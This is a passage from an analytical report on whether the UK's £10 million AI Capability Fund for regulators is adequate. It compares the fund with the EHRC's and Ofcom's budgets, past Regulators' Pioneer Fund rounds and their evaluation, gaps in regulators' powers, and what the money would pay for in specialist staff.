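There is no sign yet of a second competition open to regulators generally. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced hundreds of millions of pounds for AI ahead of the Budget. The security measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) include another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and preparatory work on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents in cyber security. None of these measures is a fund for sectoral regulators' AI capabilities.

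## How much a fund of this size can do

£10 million is a normal sum for a round of British government grants to regulators. It can pay for a useful set of trials, but not for many staff. Whether it was enough depends on whether the less prepared regulators mainly lacked tools or staff.

### Yardsticks closer to the work

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain, depends on public money. In February 2026 its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its statutory functions (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She expected a small cost-of-living increase in the coming year. An equal share of the £10 million fund, about £714,000, would be 4% of one year's budget, or 2% a year over the two years DSIT had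 planned.

Stephenson called the freeze a 35% cut. If that means the budget buys 35% less, the commission would need about £26.3 million (£17.1 million ÷ 0.65) to do what £17.1 million once paid for, a shortfall of £9.2 million a year. Making up that shortfall at one regulator for one year would have used almost all of the £10 million fund. The estimate is rough and covers all of the commission's work, including gender pay gap reporting, which it took on during the freeze. But it suggests that the commission's difficulty with AI is partly due to a general shortage of money.

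Ofcom, by contrast, is funded by fees. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the same session that it had around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. If each costs £100,000 a year with overheads (an assumption, as in the earlier example), they cost £6 million a year. The whole fund would pay for them for 20 months, and £714,000 would cover about six weeks. That supports the ministers' preference for regulators with less expertise. But Ofcom's headcount doesn't show how many specialists are enough. Ofcom estimates that its online safety rules cover around 150,000 services.

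The Regulators' Pioneer Fund, the older grant scheme for regulators' experiments, is the closest precedent. These are its four rounds:

| Round | Total awarded | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | Up to £10 million | 14 | £714,000 |
| Second (2021) | Up to £3.7 million | 21 | £176,000 |
| Third (projects from 2023) | Up to £12 million | 24 | £500,000 |
| Fourth (2025) | £8.9 million | 16 | £556,000 |

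The average Pioneer Fund grant in 2018 was the same as the equal share that the Commons science committee calculated in 2024, so that share would have paid for roughly one Pioneer Fund project per regulator. Ofcom's 2018 project cost nearly £700,000 and tested blockchain as a way of managing telephone numbers, according to UKAuthority, a publication on public-sector technology. Greg Clark welcomed the awards as Business Secretary and later chaired the committee that called the same sum "clearly insufficient" for AI. The two views are compatible because the Pioneer Fund paid for selected experiments and was not meant to prepare every regulator for a technology used across the economy.

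The precedent shows what governments usually spend on such schemes, which may not be what regulators need. Much of the money also goes to other bodies. The awards listed in DSIT's press release for the fourth round, *Government cuts red tape to revolutionise public services with cutting-edge tech* (2025), include grants to councils, a fire brigade and the body that classifies films. Of the thirteen regulators that ministers wrote to in 2024, only the MHRA and the Information Commissioner's Office won awards. They received three, worth £1.45 million together, or about a sixth of the total.

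In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, twelve times the £10 million fund. The Treasury's statement gives no period for spending it, so the two can't be compared by year. Ministers were willing to pay far more than £10 million for AI expertise inside central government. But the institute tests the most advanced models and develops technical standards, while a regulator checking whether a lender's software discriminates has a different and probably cheaper job. In the same statement, the Chancellor promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, the same amount that regulators were promised as a one-off.

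### What earlier grants achieved

The Pioneer Fund's third round provides the best evidence on what small grants can do. *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3* (National Centre for Social Research, 2025) studied nine eight-month projects at seven regulators and two local authorities. Researchers interviewed the project leads at the start and end. They also spoke to five leads from the 2018 round, and to bodies that had applied unsuccessfully or had not applied. They compared these accounts and the projects' progress reports with a "theory of change", a step-by-step description of how the grants were supposed to work.

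Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the projects. They knew the work best but had reasons to think well of it, and some may have hoped for another grant. The researchers had not yet interviewed the businesses meant to benefit, and the final interviews took place too soon after the projects to tell whether approvals had become faster.

The project leads most valued the time the grant saved them. They said their organisations had little money for anything beyond daily regulatory duties, and that without the grant the work would have come two to ten years later or not at all. They considered the fund the only reason for their results, which is probably too strong. The unsuccessful applicants offer a rough comparison. Some gave up their ideas for lack of money, while others continued more slowly or in pieces. The grants therefore seem to have produced some work that would otherwise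 have happened later or not at all.

Hiring was harder. Successful applicants had four to five weeks over Christmas, between the award and the start date, to recruit staff and sign up partners. Some started late and had to narrow their projects. Several relied on contractors, and one contractor failed to deliver the innovation it was supposed to develop and test. The fund paid monthly in arrears, and some leads worried about losing money they had not spent by the end of the financial year.

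Previous winners coped better with applying because they knew the form and had already lined up staff and contractors. First-time applicants found the language technical, and one lead had to consult an aerospace company to write the bid. This supports the suspicion that the AI Capability Fund, which also made regulators compete, favoured those that were already well prepared.

The findings on culture are mixed. Some regulators came to see supporting innovation as part of their job, but the change did not always spread beyond the project team. One lead doubted that the project had had a "massive impact" and said that not all staff knew what it was. The 2018 projects had more lasting effects. One regulator's innovation and technology team grew from two people to about four, and another regulator reorganised a group of ten into one of nearly 200. Only five of the fourteen projects from that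 round are represented, so it is hard to know how typical these effects were. The researchers found limited evidence of new products or services, even after five years.

In its press release for the fourth round, DSIT cited the evaluation as showing that the fund had embedded innovation "more deeply within their organisations", but left out the caveat about project teams.

Some grants led to further work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's first AI sandbox was one of the nine projects, and in 2025 the regulator won money from the AI Capability Fund for another. The MHRA used its 2018 grant to develop artificial patient data for checking medical algorithms, and seven years later it won a grant to test such data in clinical trials. This is roughly what ministers meant by a "jumpstart". But both regulators were still competing for short grants for work they had begun years earlier, which suggests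 that their first grants had not led to permanent budgets for that work.

### Where money is the obstacle

According to the transcript of the February 2026 hearing, only one of the three regulators that gave evidence, the EHRC, described money as a major obstacle, although Computer Weekly's headline called lack of resources the "greatest hurdle". Breeze said that the pace of change was Ofcom's biggest challenge and that Ofcom was "resourced to meet" it. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office said the office could always do more with more money but worked within its budget.

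The EHRC's argument is persuasive because it already has many of the powers it needs. If an AI system seems to discriminate, the commission can demand evidence and examine the data behind the system. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the problem in dealing with bias was less a lack of powers than a lack of capacity. She described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's support. A grant for technical tools might help prove such a case, but it would not pay for lawyers in similar cases.

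Stephenson said that with more money the commission would look at AI in social security and criminal justice, where she thought there was less regulation, and would help other regulators understand equality law. Local Government Lawyer reported the commission as saying that it would need extra resources to apply the white paper's five principles and that the government had not provided any.

In January 2025 ministers had promised to assess what regulators needed before that year's Spending Review. Stephenson said ministers never had that discussion with the EHRC. Three weeks later a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether existing routes to redress could cope with very large-scale harm from AI. Narayan cited the AI Capability Fund and Ofcom's hiring of machine-learning engineers, and said the question remained a concern. Neither example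 helps the EHRC, which is not among the fund's known recipients.

### Where it is not

None of the three regulators can refuse approval to a new AI product before its release, and no grant would change that. Firms must consult the Information Commissioner's Office about some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto. Narayan answered that most regulators hold companies responsible after release, as they do with other technologies, while the AI Security Institute tests models beforehand and works with developers to reduce the risks. The institute's work may well prevent some harm, but the institute has no statutory basis and cannot give the EHRC or Ofcom the power to block a release.

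Parliament chose other limits, such as not giving Ofcom the power to act against legal misinformation unless it falls within the rules protecting children. Ministers have been more willing to close gaps where they see a specific harm. Narayan said they had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring more AI chatbots under the online safety rules. But he had not seen a review of gaps across AI as a whole, two years after DSIT promised to examine regulators' powers and remits.

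New powers can also save a regulator money. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 will let the Information Commissioner's Office require a company to pay a third party for a technical report on its system. The regulator still needs someone who can understand the report, but it does not have to pay for the whole examination. A grant would have to be quite large to have the same effect across many investigations.

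In financial services, the regulators' approach seems to matter more than their budgets. The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the government, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about AI's risks to consumers and the financial system, as the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais reported in *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A small grant would change little at either regulator, so if they are doing too little, the more likely reasons are how they judge the risks and what ministers ask of them. In January 2026, ministers wrote to 19 regulators asking for plans to enable AI innovation, so regulators would probably spend some of any new money on that. Malcolm told the human rights committee that promoting growth and protecting the public need not conflict.

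In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), high-risk systems would need approval before use, and the regulator could take systems off the market. This would supply the missing powers, but the new body would also need specialists and might recruit them from regulators that already have too few. Stephenson had said that the government's first step should be to fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work.

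By then there was a new prime minister, and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had replaced DSIT. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had still not appeared on 1 December, when campaigners and experts complained to the prime minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### Posts that last

How many people £714,000 would employ depends on what a specialist costs. Ministers published no staffing estimate for the fund, so the table uses three assumed figures, each covering pay and overheads for a year:

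| Assumed yearly cost | Specialists for one year | For two years | For five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £75,000 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| £100,000 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| £150,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

An equal share of the fund would pay for one or two people for five years. They could advise colleagues, question a supplier's claims and recognise when a case needs outside help. The same money would pay for a small team for two years, but a regulator that took six months to recruit would have the team for only 18 months. The best candidates may not want such a short job, and those who take it may start looking for another before the work is finished.

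Concentrating the money on fewer regulators would help them but would not solve this problem. At £100,000 a year each, the fund would pay for 50 specialists for two years, fewer than Ofcom says it has. Keeping seven specialists at each of fourteen regulators for five years would cost £49 million before any pay rises, nearly five times the fund.

Even a project with a clear end, such as developing a test for biased recruitment software, has later costs, because the regulator has to keep paying staff to update the test when employers change their software.
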